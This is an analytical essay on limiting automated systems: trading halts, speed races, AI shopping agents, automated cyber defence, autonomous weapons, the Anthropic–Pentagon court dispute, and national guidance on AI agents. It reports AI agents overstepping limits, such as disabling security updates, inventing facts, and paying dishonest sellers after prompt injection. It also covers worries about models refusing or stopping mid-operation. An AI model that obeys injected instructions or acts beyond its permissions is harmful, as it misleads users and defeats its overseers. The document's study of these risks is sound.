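After the flash crash, US regulators and exchanges agreed on common price limits for individual shares. Since 2013, shares in most large companies have been able to trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes, with wider limits for smaller companies and near the end of the day. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for at least five minutes, and the exchange reopens it with an auction.

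Other circuit breakers halt the entire US stock market. Until late afternoon, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the rest of the day.

The limits on individual shares worked poorly on 24 August 2015. Prices had fallen around the world overnight, and US markets opened in disorder. The exchanges paused trading 1,278 times, in 471 shares and funds. Many of those funds hold baskets of shares, and traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying one and selling the other. With some of the shares paused, traders couldn't tell what the basket was worth, so they pulled back from trading. About a fifth of exchange-traded funds and similar products fell by 20% or more at some point that day, compared with about one in twenty ordinary shares.

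Pausing one part of a connected system can harm other parts. In response, the exchanges kept the pauses but changed how they reopen trading in shares afterward.

Another objection is that investors sell faster as prices near the limit, because they want to get out before trading stops. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose an investor has to raise cash today, and borrowing it instead would cost 3% of the value of the shares. If the investor sees a 10% chance that a halt will prevent the sale, it is worth accepting a price up to 0.3% lower to sell now. If that chance rises to 60% as prices near the limit, it is worth accepting up to 1.8% less. These early sales push prices still closer to the limit.

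China's experience in January 2016 looks like a strong case of this. Its new circuit breaker paused trading for 15 minutes when an index of large companies fell 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the index hit both limits. On 7 January it hit the first limit within 15 minutes of opening and the second a couple of minutes after trading resumed. The authorities suspended the rule that night. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, the economists Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing modelled a market with a circuit breaker and found that the possibility of a halt lowers prices and makes them more volatile near the limit.

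In the US, by contrast, the 7% breaker halted the market four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and a group of exchanges and trading firms that studied those days found no significant magnet effect. Prices kept falling after some of the halts, as one would expect when the news really was bad. The design of the breakers may explain much of the difference between the two countries. In China, the threshold for closing the market for the day was only two percentage points beyond the threshold for a short pause, compared with 13 points in the US.

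A company that halts its own payment agent has less to worry about, because a supplier who expects the halt can do little except send the invoice earlier, and will still get paid the next day. The danger of stopping one part of a connected system still applies, for instance if a warehouse won't release goods until the agent has paid for them.

### Why firms race for speed

Trading halts take effect when a market is already in trouble. In ordinary times, firms compete to be faster by amounts no investor would notice, and most of them would be better off if they all stopped.

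Suppose two trading firms compete for $10 million a year in profits that go to whoever reacts first to news. If they are equally fast, they share the profits. Faster equipment costs each firm $3 million a year.

| Profit in $ millions | Firm B stays slow | Firm B buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A stays slow | A: 5, B: 5 | A: 0, B: 7 |
| Firm A buys speed | A: 7, B: 0 | A: 2, B: 2 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by buying speed, since 7 beats 5 and 2 beats 0. The same is true for B, so both buy it and earn $2 million each instead of $5 million. They would be better off with a promise to stay slow, but each would gain by breaking it. In this simple game,

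*both firms buy speed if it costs less than half the prize*

A regulator can stop the race by banning the equipment, making it cost more than half the prize, or shrinking the prize.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured how much traders actually stand to gain by being fastest. Suppose a trader has offered to sell a share at £10.00 when news makes it worth £10.02. The trader tries to cancel the offer while other firms try to buy at the old price, and the exchange acts on whichever message arrives first. Ordinary market data show only who won. Aquilina and colleagues obtained nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015, including failed attempts to buy or cancel, so they could also see who lost.

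The researchers found about one race a minute for each share in the UK's hundred largest listed companies. The winner typically beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races made up about 22% of trading volume. In about 4% of races, the winning message had arrived slightly later than the losing one because of small random delays in the exchange's computers. Six firms won 82% of the races. An average race was worth only about £2, but the researchers estimate that races across the world's stock markets are worth about $5 billion a year in total.

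Investors pay for these races because anyone who offers to trade must charge slightly more to cover the risk of cancelling the offer too late. This adds about £50 to the cost of a £1 million trade. Ending the races would reduce the cost of making immediate trades by an estimated 17%.

These figures don't show that fast trading is bad overall. Aquilina and colleagues accept that the move from human traders to computers made trading cheaper. The worldwide total of $5 billion is extrapolated from one exchange in 2015, and it measures the money firms compete for, not what they waste on cables and chips. But it is hard to see what society gains when a firm reacts to public news 5 millionths of a second sooner.

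### Delays and batches

The US exchange IEX sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. Some orders on IEX follow the market price automatically, and the exchange updates those without the delay. By the time a fast trader's order comes out of the cable, the old price is no longer available. Exempting these updates matters because delaying everyone equally wouldn't change who arrives first.

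Other exchanges have proposed delaying only the traders who want to accept an offer, so that whoever made the offer has time to cancel it. This protects market makers more directly, but an offer is worth less to everyone else if its maker can withdraw it when someone tries to accept it. The SEC rejected one such plan in 2020. According to Aquilina and colleagues, regulators had not broadly agreed on which rules, if any, were right.

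They favour frequent batch auctions, which work as follows.

1. The exchange collects orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second.
2. It ignores the order in which they arrived.
3. It finds the single price at which the most shares can change hands.
4. Everyone who trades in that batch pays or receives that price.

With the £10.00 offer, the seller usually has time to cancel before the batch closes. If the seller doesn't, several firms bid for the same shares, and competition pushes the price towards £10.02, so most of the gain goes to the seller instead of the fastest buyer. Speed matters only if the news arrives so near the end of the period that one firm can react in time and another can't:

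*share of news for which speed matters = speed advantage ÷ length of the batch*

If orders are processed in batches every tenth of a second, a firm that is 10 millionths of a second faster than its rivals benefits from its speed only one time in 10,000. The profit from being faster shrinks by about the same factor, so it no longer pays to buy the faster equipment.

Batches also have drawbacks. Investors wait slightly longer and can't be sure of the price when they send an order. The Taiwan Stock Exchange ran an auction every few seconds for years before switching to continuous trading in 2020. Exchanges also earn money by selling fast connections and data feeds to firms that compete on speed, so they have little reason to make speed worthless.

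### Markets where AI agents buy and sell

Companies are building AI agents that shop for people, and some of these agents reward sellers for speed. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which AI buyers ordered meals or hired building contractors, and AI sellers answered their questions and made offers. Buyers had to find the cheapest seller that met all of the customer's requirements.

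Every model the researchers tested strongly favoured the first offer to arrive. Buyers picked it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never picked the third. The researchers describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering quickly. The gap was smaller for GPT-4.1, the least biased model, which chose the first contractor 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. In such a market a restaurant gains more from answering faster than from better food or lower prices, which would give sellers the same reason to race as the two trading firms.

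Some buyers were also easy to manipulate. The researchers had sellers invent awards and reviews, frighten buyers about competitors, or hide instructions in their descriptions (prompt injection). Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send all their payments to the dishonest seller. Most models did worse when given more search results, and Claude Sonnet 4's customers lost about 65% of their benefit when it chose from 100 results instead of three. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists lead agents to contact more unsuitable sellers, one of whom then answers first.

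The obvious remedy is a small batch auction. The marketplace could hold all offers for a minute and then show them to the buyer together, in random order. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gives some support for this. When 28 models chose between hotels shown side by side, only five, all of them small, mostly took whichever hotel came first, and 21 of the other 23 clearly favoured lower prices. The order should still be random, because shopping agents in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) had a strong bias towards the first option. That study also found that marketing cues could make up for a higher price.

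Waiting for more offers won't help an agent that bargains badly. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a 2026 follow-up with some newer models, an AI buyer negotiated with one seller who always made the first offer. Nearly every negotiation ended in a deal, but the buyers saved almost none of the money they could have. GPT-4.1 made little effort in 95% of cases. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gathered information and pushed back, but still got a poor price about 90% of the time. Telling the agents to push harder for their users improved the results only a little.

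The first offer may also set expectations for the rest of the market. In the trading experiments in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the opening offer influenced AI traders on the other side too, though they didn't have to start near it. A batch of sealed offers would also prevent this, because traders would choose their prices without seeing anyone else's.

AI sellers can also bankrupt each other. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) had five AI-run firms sell the same product for a simulated year, setting new prices every day. When each customer compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt after undercutting one another below cost, and the survivors then charged more than three times their cost. With GPT-5.4, 67% went bankrupt, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 none did. These figures come from only three runs for each model.

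Karten and colleagues compare this to the flash crash. The comparison is loose, since the firms failed because they competed too hard on price rather than because buyers disappeared. But in both cases, programs whose strategies were individually reasonable did badly together. Instructing firms to keep their prices above cost helped when customers saw few prices. When customers compared all five firms, at least 65% of firms went bankrupt with every model, even if all five had that instruction. A minimum price set in the shop's software would prevent sales below cost, although a firm could still fail by buying too much stock.

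### When the defender has to be fast

The main objection to limiting speed is that, in computer security, attackers won't slow down. In January 2003 a self-copying program called Slammer initially doubled the number of infected computers about every 8.5 seconds. At that pace, one infected machine becomes about 130 in a minute, before anyone has read the first alarm. AI can now speed up attacks that used to need skilled people at every step. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, at times sending several requests a second.

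In *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, Hoffman (2021) expected that future defences might isolate or repair infected machines and set up decoys without waiting for a person. He was mainly concerned with conflict between states, but the weaknesses he describes would affect companies too. Attackers can fool such a defence, much as they fool prompt injection detectors, or make it treat harmless files as dangerous until its owners stop trusting it.

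A fast defence can cause damage without any attacker. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' computers and crashed about 8.5 million of them, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start and needed repair by hand. CrowdStrike had automated this kind of update because new threats spread quickly, and it has since sent updates to customers in stages.

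So it isn't enough that a defender can reverse the command. The harm done in the meantime has to be reversible too, or at least small. A simple test compares the two possible mistakes:

*act automatically if chance of a real attack × harm from waiting > chance of a false alarm × harm from acting*

Suppose 10% of alarms are real, and waiting ten minutes for a person to respond to a real one costs $20,000. The expected cost of waiting is then $2,000 per alarm. Disconnecting an office laptop for an hour might cost $50. Because 90% of alarms are false, the expected cost of disconnecting it by mistake is $45 per alarm, so the software should act at once. If disconnecting the company's online shop costs $10,000, the expected cost of a mistake is $9,000, and it is better to wait for the person.

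| Defensive action | If the alarm is false | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a suspicious email or payment | Someone releases it later | Software |
| End a login session | The user logs in again | Software |
| Suspend the payment agent | Suppliers wait a day | Software |
| Disconnect an office laptop | One employee can't work for an hour | Software, up to a set number of laptops |
| Install an urgent security update | A faulty update may disable every machine | Software on a few machines, then a person |
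| Disconnect a hospital's or shop's main server | Patients or customers lose the service | A person, unless the organisation has agreed otherwise in advance |
| Wipe a machine | Files may be lost for good | A person, after copying the data |
| Attack the computer that the attack seems to come from | An innocent owner suffers damage | Never software alone |

An attacker can cause false alarms on purpose, so the chance of one isn't fixed. Someone who wants to shut down an office could make every laptop look infected and let the defence disconnect them all. A cap of, say, 20 disconnections an hour prevents this, but a worm like Slammer would infect more than 20 machines in under a minute, and the cap would then keep the defence from disconnecting the rest. A company can reduce the problem by dividing its network in advance, so that when the defence reaches the cap, it cuts the links between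 departments and leaves each department running.

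## Limits on weapons and military AI

A warship that switches off its defences during a missile attack may sink, while a company that splits up its network loses an afternoon's work. In war, the enemy chooses many of a system's inputs, the side that holds back may lose, and nobody can halt both sides at once as an exchange halts its traders. Even so, armed forces have accepted limits on automatic weapons for more than a century. One of the Hague Conventions of 1907 required drifting naval mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control.

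### Damage before anyone can step in

Scharre compares four weapons that attack enemy radars, two real and two hypothetical, to show how much autonomy adds to the damage a failing weapon can do before a person corrects it. Suppose that all four mistake a friendly radar for an enemy one and each drone carries eight missiles.

| Weapon | Who chooses each target | Most wrong attacks before a person can step in |
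|---|---|---|
| HARM, a missile that homes in on a radar | The aircrew | 1 |
| Harpy, a munition that circles over a wide area looking for radars | The weapon | 1 |
| Drone that asks before each shot | An operator | 1 |
| Drone that doesn't ask | The drone | 8 |

If a force flew 50 drones that can attack without an operator's approval, all with the same software fault, they could make 400 wrong attacks. Fifty drones that need approval for each attack could make at most 50 before their operators saw the first results. The real number would probably be lower, because the first operator to notice the fault would warn the others.

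Identical machines have failed together. Eight F-22 fighters on their first Pacific deployment lost all their onboard computers when they crossed the International Date Line. No test had revealed what the software would do there, even though the line's location was well known. Scharre also cites estimates that even rigorously tested software has 0.1 to 0.5 errors per thousand lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so at that rate it would have 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would be harmless, but nobody knows which errors could cause a failure.

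This argument is about the size of a failure, but an autonomous weapon might still fail less often. Suppose each of the 50 operators has a 2% chance of approving one wrong target during an operation. Together they average one wrong attack per operation. If the drones that attack without an operator's approval have a 0.1% chance of hitting the fault they all share, they average only 0.4 wrong attacks. But that average comes from 999 operations without a mistake and one with 400, which could destroy an army's own air defences in an afternoon. A commander could reasonably prefer the operators despite their higher average.

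### Two shootdowns and a false alarm

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can identify incoming missiles and fire at them with little human help. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it fired on Iraqi missiles nine times and on friendly aircraft twice, killing the three crew members aboard the aircraft.

On 23 March a Patriot unit's computer classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew approved the shot. ARI, a US advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate military AI, says the operator had less than ten seconds to decide. The British inquiry estimated about a minute, and thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

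The Army then ordered launchers to stay on standby, so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before any shot. Ten days later a unit's tactical director ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them. According to ARI, the order automatically triggered an engagement that killed the pilot of a US Navy fighter. The director either didn't know the order would trigger an engagement or had forgotten under pressure.

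Together, the cases show that a person's approval can be worthless, and that a safeguard can fail if its users don't understand the machine. They don't show whether Patriot would have done better or worse without people, because we know about the two wrong shots but not how many bad recommendations crews refused.

Two out of 11 is also a misleading error rate. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, so Patriot units had many chances to make this mistake. Because the Iraqi air force stayed on the ground, almost any aircraft on a screen was friendly. Even a very good classifier will produce mostly false alarms in those conditions, as the payment agent's detector did when malicious invoices were rare. A rule against firing at anything that might be an aircraft would have done little harm in that war, but could have been disastrous against an enemy with an air force.

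The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had more time and better reasons for doubt. On 26 September 1983, a new satellite system indicated one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov thought a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, distrusted the new system, and had no confirmation from ground radar. He reported the warning as a false alarm. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

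Petrov used knowledge that wasn't built into the warning system, which is the best argument for keeping a person involved. But he couldn't launch missiles himself, and others would also have had to believe the warning, so it's unclear what would have happened if he had reported it as genuine. A simple rule requiring both satellites and radar to detect an attack would also have stopped this false alarm, without relying on an unusually calm officer. The story is famous because he was right, but if the attack had been real, the same judgement would have wasted minutes his commanders needed.

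### Escalation at machine speed

A person also slows down an exchange between two machines. Suppose two rival navies patrol a strait with autonomous boats that return fire, and a fault makes one boat shoot first. If every reply is r times as large as the attack before it,

*size of the nth reply = size of the first attack × rⁿ*

If r is 1.1 and each reply takes ten seconds, the boats exchange 30 replies in five minutes, and the last is 17 times as large as the first attack. If someone has to approve each reply and takes five minutes, there's only one reply in that time, and it's 10% larger than the attack. If r is below 1, the exchange dies out by itself.

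This can happen even if no boat malfunctions after the first shot, much as the programs in the flash crash all worked as their owners intended. The boats would eventually run out of ammunition, but by then the two governments might be at war.

Either navy could stop the chain of retaliation alone by having its boats return fire once and then wait for orders. This makes the problem easier to solve than the traders' race for speed, where a firm that slows down loses. But boats that wait may be sunk if the attack is real.

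No war is known to have started this way, so concern about the danger rests on reasoning and on analogies with markets. Governments do take it seriously for nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents affirmed that people should keep control of any decision to use them.

### Limits a commander can set

A commander has several options between approving every shot and releasing a weapon without conditions. The table applies these options to a hypothetical munition that searches for missile launchers.

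| Limit | Example | What it prevents | How an enemy can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Launchers only, never people | Attacks on soldiers who are surrendering | Disguise a launcher as a lorry |
| Area | A box of 10 square kilometres | Attacks on the next town | Drive out of the box |
| Duration | 20 minutes, after which it disarms itself | Attacks after the situation has changed | Hide for 20 minutes |
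| Number of engagements | One | A repeated mistake | Put out a decoy |
| Supervision | An operator sees each target and can refuse it | Obvious errors | Present more targets than the operator can check |
| Deactivation | An operator can switch it off | Further attacks after someone finds a fault | Jam the signal |

Area matters a great deal because a weapon that searches more ground meets more things it could mistake for a target:

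*expected false identifications = lookalikes per km² × area in km² × chance of mistaking one for a target*

Suppose there are two lorries per square kilometre, and a munition mistakes 1% of them for launchers. In an area of 100 square kilometres, it would make two false identifications on average. If the area also contains one real launcher, which the munition recognises 90% of the time, and it attacks the first thing it identifies, it will hit a lorry about 60% of the time. In an area of 10 square kilometres, the same software would hit a lorry only about 10% of the time. But shrinking the area works only if the commander has good enough intelligence to know which small area contains the launcher.

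A time limit works similarly, because the longer the munition stays, the more lorries will drive into the box. International law already sets numerical time limits for landmines scattered by aircraft or artillery. Under a 1996 protocol, at least 90% of those aimed at people must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

Limits on area, time and ammunition, like the payment agent's ceiling, don't depend on anyone watching. A supervisor can catch errors that these limits allow, such as an attack on an ambulance inside the permitted area.

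### The US directive, the Red Cross and the UN

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. ARI described it as current in April 2026. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposed stricter international rules in 2021.

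| Question | US directive | Red Cross proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The US military | Nobody, unless governments adopt the rules |
| May an autonomous weapon target people? | Yes, if senior officials approve the weapon | No |
| What if its effects are too unpredictable? | Developers must test it realistically and reduce the risk of failure | Ban it |
| What limits apply to area and time? | It must stay within what the commander intends, or stop or ask | Law should limit both, along with the scale of use |
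| Where may it be used? | Wherever the laws of war and the commander's orders allow | Only where civilians and civilian objects are absent |
| What must people do? | Exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Supervise it, and be able to intervene and switch it off in time |

The directive doesn't require a person to approve each target. A commander can meet its requirement for human judgement by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then picks its own targets. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and before use. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming weapons are exempt from that review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in an emergency.

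The Red Cross rules would be easier to apply to some weapons than others. A tank is a military object wherever it is, so a machine can in principle recognise it as a lawful target. Whether a person is a lawful target depends on what that person is doing, and a soldier who is surrendering may look much like one who is reaching for a rifle. That is a good reason to treat people differently from tanks, but the ban on targeting people would put an army facing infantry at a disadvantage, and the rule about civilians would prevent the use of these weapons in many of the places where wars happen.

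Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 without agreeing on binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations. Before the November conference in Geneva, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting these negotiations. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

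The talks take place under a weapons convention that 128 countries have ratified, and any one of them can block a decision. Russia blocked formal negotiations this time, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Activists also blamed the US for resisting stronger language. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement, though she acknowledged that it might fall short.

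Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. The US, Russia and China never joined that treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. A ban without the main military powers can still change what other countries consider acceptable, but members may leave it when they feel threatened.

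### Can a battlefield be an operating domain?

Military AI is harder to restrict to its intended environment than a self-driving car. Carmakers can measure rain, count lanes and map stop signs, but armies, which can also measure the weather, face enemies who can move landmarks, disguise vehicles and send false signals. EFF's 2018 advice to avoid machine learning wherever adversaries can supply its input would therefore rule out using it with most battlefield sensors.

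A system can also encounter conditions it wasn't trained for without any enemy action. Developers first trained Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite images, mainly on images from Afghanistan. ARI reports that it worked badly when analysts tried to track refugees in Ukraine, where the landscape was different. Developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine to its training data. A model's confidence scores may not drop in unfamiliar conditions, leaving the operator without warning.

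AI agents that help commanders are even harder to confine. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing, but Richard and colleagues identified eight assumptions behind ordinary testing that are less reliable for agents. For example, testers assume they know a system's inputs and which other systems it connects to. But an agent may choose its own sources and tools during a mission, and may pass work to other agents that didn't exist during testing.

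Honest, thorough testing can still provide little evidence about how a system will perform in use. Richard and colleagues find the weakness in the argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Passing 1,000 exercises is evidence about those exercises, and someone still has to explain why the next operation will resemble them. Agents that delegate to each other also work faster, which leaves less time between a failure and its consequences.

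Richard and colleagues think better testing could support narrower claims, including one about a "bounded mission envelope". Such an envelope might allow an agent to read from six named sources and suggest routes for supply convoys, but not to order anything. The researchers also recommend making a named person responsible for whatever remains uncertain. They want the evidence to expire under stated conditions, such as a new model or a change in the enemy's jamming, so that commanders have to keep renewing approval to use the agent.

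They didn't assess whether people can supervise such agents effectively, which leaves open the question on which most official assurances depend.

Commanders can define a military operating domain in terms of what they control, such as the area, the time limit, the ammunition and the data an agent can reach, but nobody can guarantee what conditions will be like within those limits. This uncertainty matters less in some places than others. Scharre thinks that militaries could probably already use autonomous weapons lawfully against military vehicles in places without civilians, such as under the sea, within tight limits of time and space. In a city, the same weapon would need to recognise far more things, most of which it must not hit.

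### When stopping is dangerous

A ship's gun that shoots down missiles can't fall back on doing nothing, the way a robotaxi usually stops or the payment agent leaves a bill unpaid. A missile detected 15 kilometres away gives the crew 50 seconds to respond if it flies at 300 metres per second, and about 17 seconds if it flies at 900.

ARI wants US law to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before any autonomous lethal attack. That delay would use up a tenth of the time available against the slower missile and almost a third against the faster one. ARI would exempt defensive systems that must respond without delay, and would let commanders waive the rule if they notified Congress.

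For other weapons, five seconds seems too short. ARI says people need about three seconds to form a minimal understanding of a situation and continue to pick up useful information until about seven. One of the two studies it cites tested drivers, who were looking at a familiar kind of scene. ARI also argues that an operator can't process and override a recommendation when the whole engagement takes ten seconds or less. ARI calls its rule a minimum, not a guarantee, but on its own evidence an army could comply and still have operators who approve everything.

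If a drone stops when it loses its radio link, the enemy can disable it with a jammer, just as protesters disabled robotaxis with traffic cones. If it keeps choosing targets while jammed, its operators can't correct it. A reasonable compromise is to let the drone finish attacking a target that a person has already approved, within a fixed area and time, but not choose another. Drones in Ukraine have worked this way, with the pilot selecting a vehicle and software steering the drone over the last few hundred metres, where jamming is often strongest.

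Defensive systems need a fallback that keeps part of the defence running. A ship's crew that suspects a fault in its gun could restrict the gun to fast objects flying straight at the ship. The gun would still stop most missiles and would be much less likely to fire at a passing airliner. The crew would have to design and practise this fallback in advance, because they couldn't devise it in 17 seconds.

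### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 an American court heard a dispute that involved the fear of AI stopping at the wrong moment. It began when the Pentagon sought to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans, and argued that AI was not yet reliable enough to be safe in autonomous weapons.

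On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from defence contracts. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems, and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. Because Hegseth had relied on two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

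In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

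On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, since it had reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

The judges' worry is fair when a model unexpectedly refuses in the middle of an operation. It is much weaker when the restriction is known beforehand, because planners can give the forbidden task to another system or to a person. The Pentagon's decision also showed how hard it is to stop using a system suddenly. Anthropic pointed out that the department wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while calling it a security risk.

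Neither ruling decided whether AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The appeals court held that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility.

A supplier's restriction is a useful second check from outside the chain of command, but it is fragile because the customer can change suppliers. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, as of September, the Pentagon expected to have moved all its classified AI work away from Anthropic by October. If voters or legislators want a limit on autonomous weapons to last, they have to put it in law.

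### The case for more autonomy

Some common fears about autonomous weapons may be overstated. Ships have used automatic guns against missiles for decades, and accidents such as the Patriot shootdowns have been rare. Commanders have strong reasons to avoid a weapon that might attack their own troops. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2015 that military robots could reduce civilian casualties and that a ban was premature. A frightened soldier may shoot first, but a machine can wait until it is shot at, because nobody dies if it waits too long.

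ARI wants tighter rules but accepts that autonomy can keep soldiers out of danger and speed up decisions. It considers jamming the strongest case for autonomy, because a machine that needs constant contact may become useless when its side needs it most. But it adds that an unsupervised weapon is most likely to make a mistake nobody can correct while communications are jammed.

The safety record of older systems such as Patriot is weaker evidence than it looks, because these systems mostly follow rules that engineers wrote and can trace, and they work in narrow conditions. Modern AI learns its own rules, and armies want to use it against people and vehicles on the ground, where there are many more things it could hit by mistake. Arkin's argument also depends on the machine recognising what it sees, which an enemy will try to prevent.

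Scharre responds to the speed argument by saying that approving a target often takes little time, since the operator doesn't have to steer the weapon. A drone that sends one still picture and waits for a yes or no also needs to transmit much less data than one that streams video, and engineers can make a low-data radio link harder to jam. An army that invested in such links could keep people involved more often, though not always.

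The difficulty of verifying these limits is a harder objection to answer. A drone that needs human permission to fire may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could quickly remove the requirement. A government that suspects its rival of cheating has a reason to cheat too. Limits built into hardware are easier to check. The size of a drone's fuel tank and the number of missiles it carries limit how far it can fly and how many targets it can hit, whatever its software does, and an inspector can measure both.

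Armies could also keep tamper-proof records of who approved each attack, but they would be reluctant to share them with an enemy if doing so revealed how their weapons choose targets. They have a better reason to keep the records for their own use, since an army that can't tell which of its weapons fired without approval can't find the fault before other copies of the weapon do the same.

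## Rules and guidance that limit AI agents

Most of what governments have published on AI agents is advice, so a company that gives its payment agent too much authority usually breaks no rule written for agents. By contrast, a robotaxi company or a stockbroker can lose its licence for running an automated system outside its limits. A court may still consult the advice on agents when deciding whether a company took reasonable care, and governments can make their own departments follow it.

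### The advice of six security agencies

The fullest advice came in May 2026 from the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies. The agencies want organisations to limit agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether they need an agent at all. If a repetitive task has little value, eliminating it may be safer than automating it.

They worry about excessive permissions, as in their example of the hijacked procurement agent, but also about other kinds of failure. Software may check an agent's permissions only when the agent starts, so an attacker who takes over a connected tool a week later can still use those permissions. An agent told to keep a server running may disable security updates because they require a restart. In a chain of agents, one may invent a fact that the others accept, and afterwards nobody can tell which agent caused the mistake.

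The table applies the agencies' main recommendations to the payment agent.

| Recommendation | For the payment agent | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy in phases, and reduce autonomy again after failures | It drafts payments for a month, then pays small bills | A patient fraudster behaves well until the limit rises |
| Add human control points before, during and after a task | A clerk approves new bank accounts and can stop the agent | The clerk may approve without reading |
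| Allow only listed tools, in versions that someone has checked | It can look up orders and submit payments | A listed tool may do more than its name suggests |
| Isolate agents from each other and from their own logs | It can't reach payroll or edit its payment history | It still needs a connection to the bank |
| Stop and refer uncertain cases to a person | It leaves a strange invoice unpaid | A hijacked agent may not be uncertain |
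| Limit the rate and length of its work | The software interrupts it after an unusually long run | One large payment takes a second |

It is hard to make an AI agent stop when it is uncertain. The agencies note that developers typically train language models to give answers people rate highly, rather than to recognise the limits of their knowledge. The payment software should therefore decide when a case is uncertain, for example when an invoice doesn't match an order.

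The agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and having a person also approve when the stakes are high. Copies of one model tend to be fooled by the same deceptive email, so at least one of the agents should see only the company's order records.

The advice is also slightly inconsistent. If agents do only low-risk tasks, they should never need a person's approval to reset a system or delete critical records, yet the agencies recommend such approval. The advice makes most sense if the assigned task should be low-risk and the controls are there in case the agent goes beyond it. The agencies tell organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but don't define a threshold for low risk, so different organisations could set very different ones.

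Nobody checks whether organisations follow any of this. The guidance carries a disclaimer that it is general and isn't legal advice.

### Other national approaches

In its guide for the public service, the Government of Canada tells departments to name a person responsible for each AI agent, and to pause, reassign or switch off the agent when that person leaves. An agent should have read-only access by default, and get permission to send or change something only for the step that needs it. Departments also have to plan how much human oversight the agent will require, who will provide it, and how to handle reviewer fatigue.

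One of the guide's examples shows why a list of permissions can mislead. An agent drafts replies to members of the public and routes their requests. During a busy period it starts closing cases, which nobody intended, because the ticketing software automatically marks a case as resolved after certain replies. In the safer version, the agent can't send final replies or change a case's status. If it triggers a closure anyway, it pauses and alerts staff, who can reopen the case in one step. The payment agent could have the same problem if marking an invoice as "matched" made the accounting software pay it overnight.

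The guide refers departments to Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which does bind them. The directive requires an impact assessment before a department uses software to make or help make administrative decisions. A person must make the final decision in the cases with the greatest impact.

Singapore published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. Under it, companies should weigh factors such as access to sensitive data and whether an action is reversible, then limit the agent's tools and require human approval at significant points, but they don't have to confine agents to low-risk tasks. They should also check that the people giving approval are still paying attention, a step few other official texts mention.

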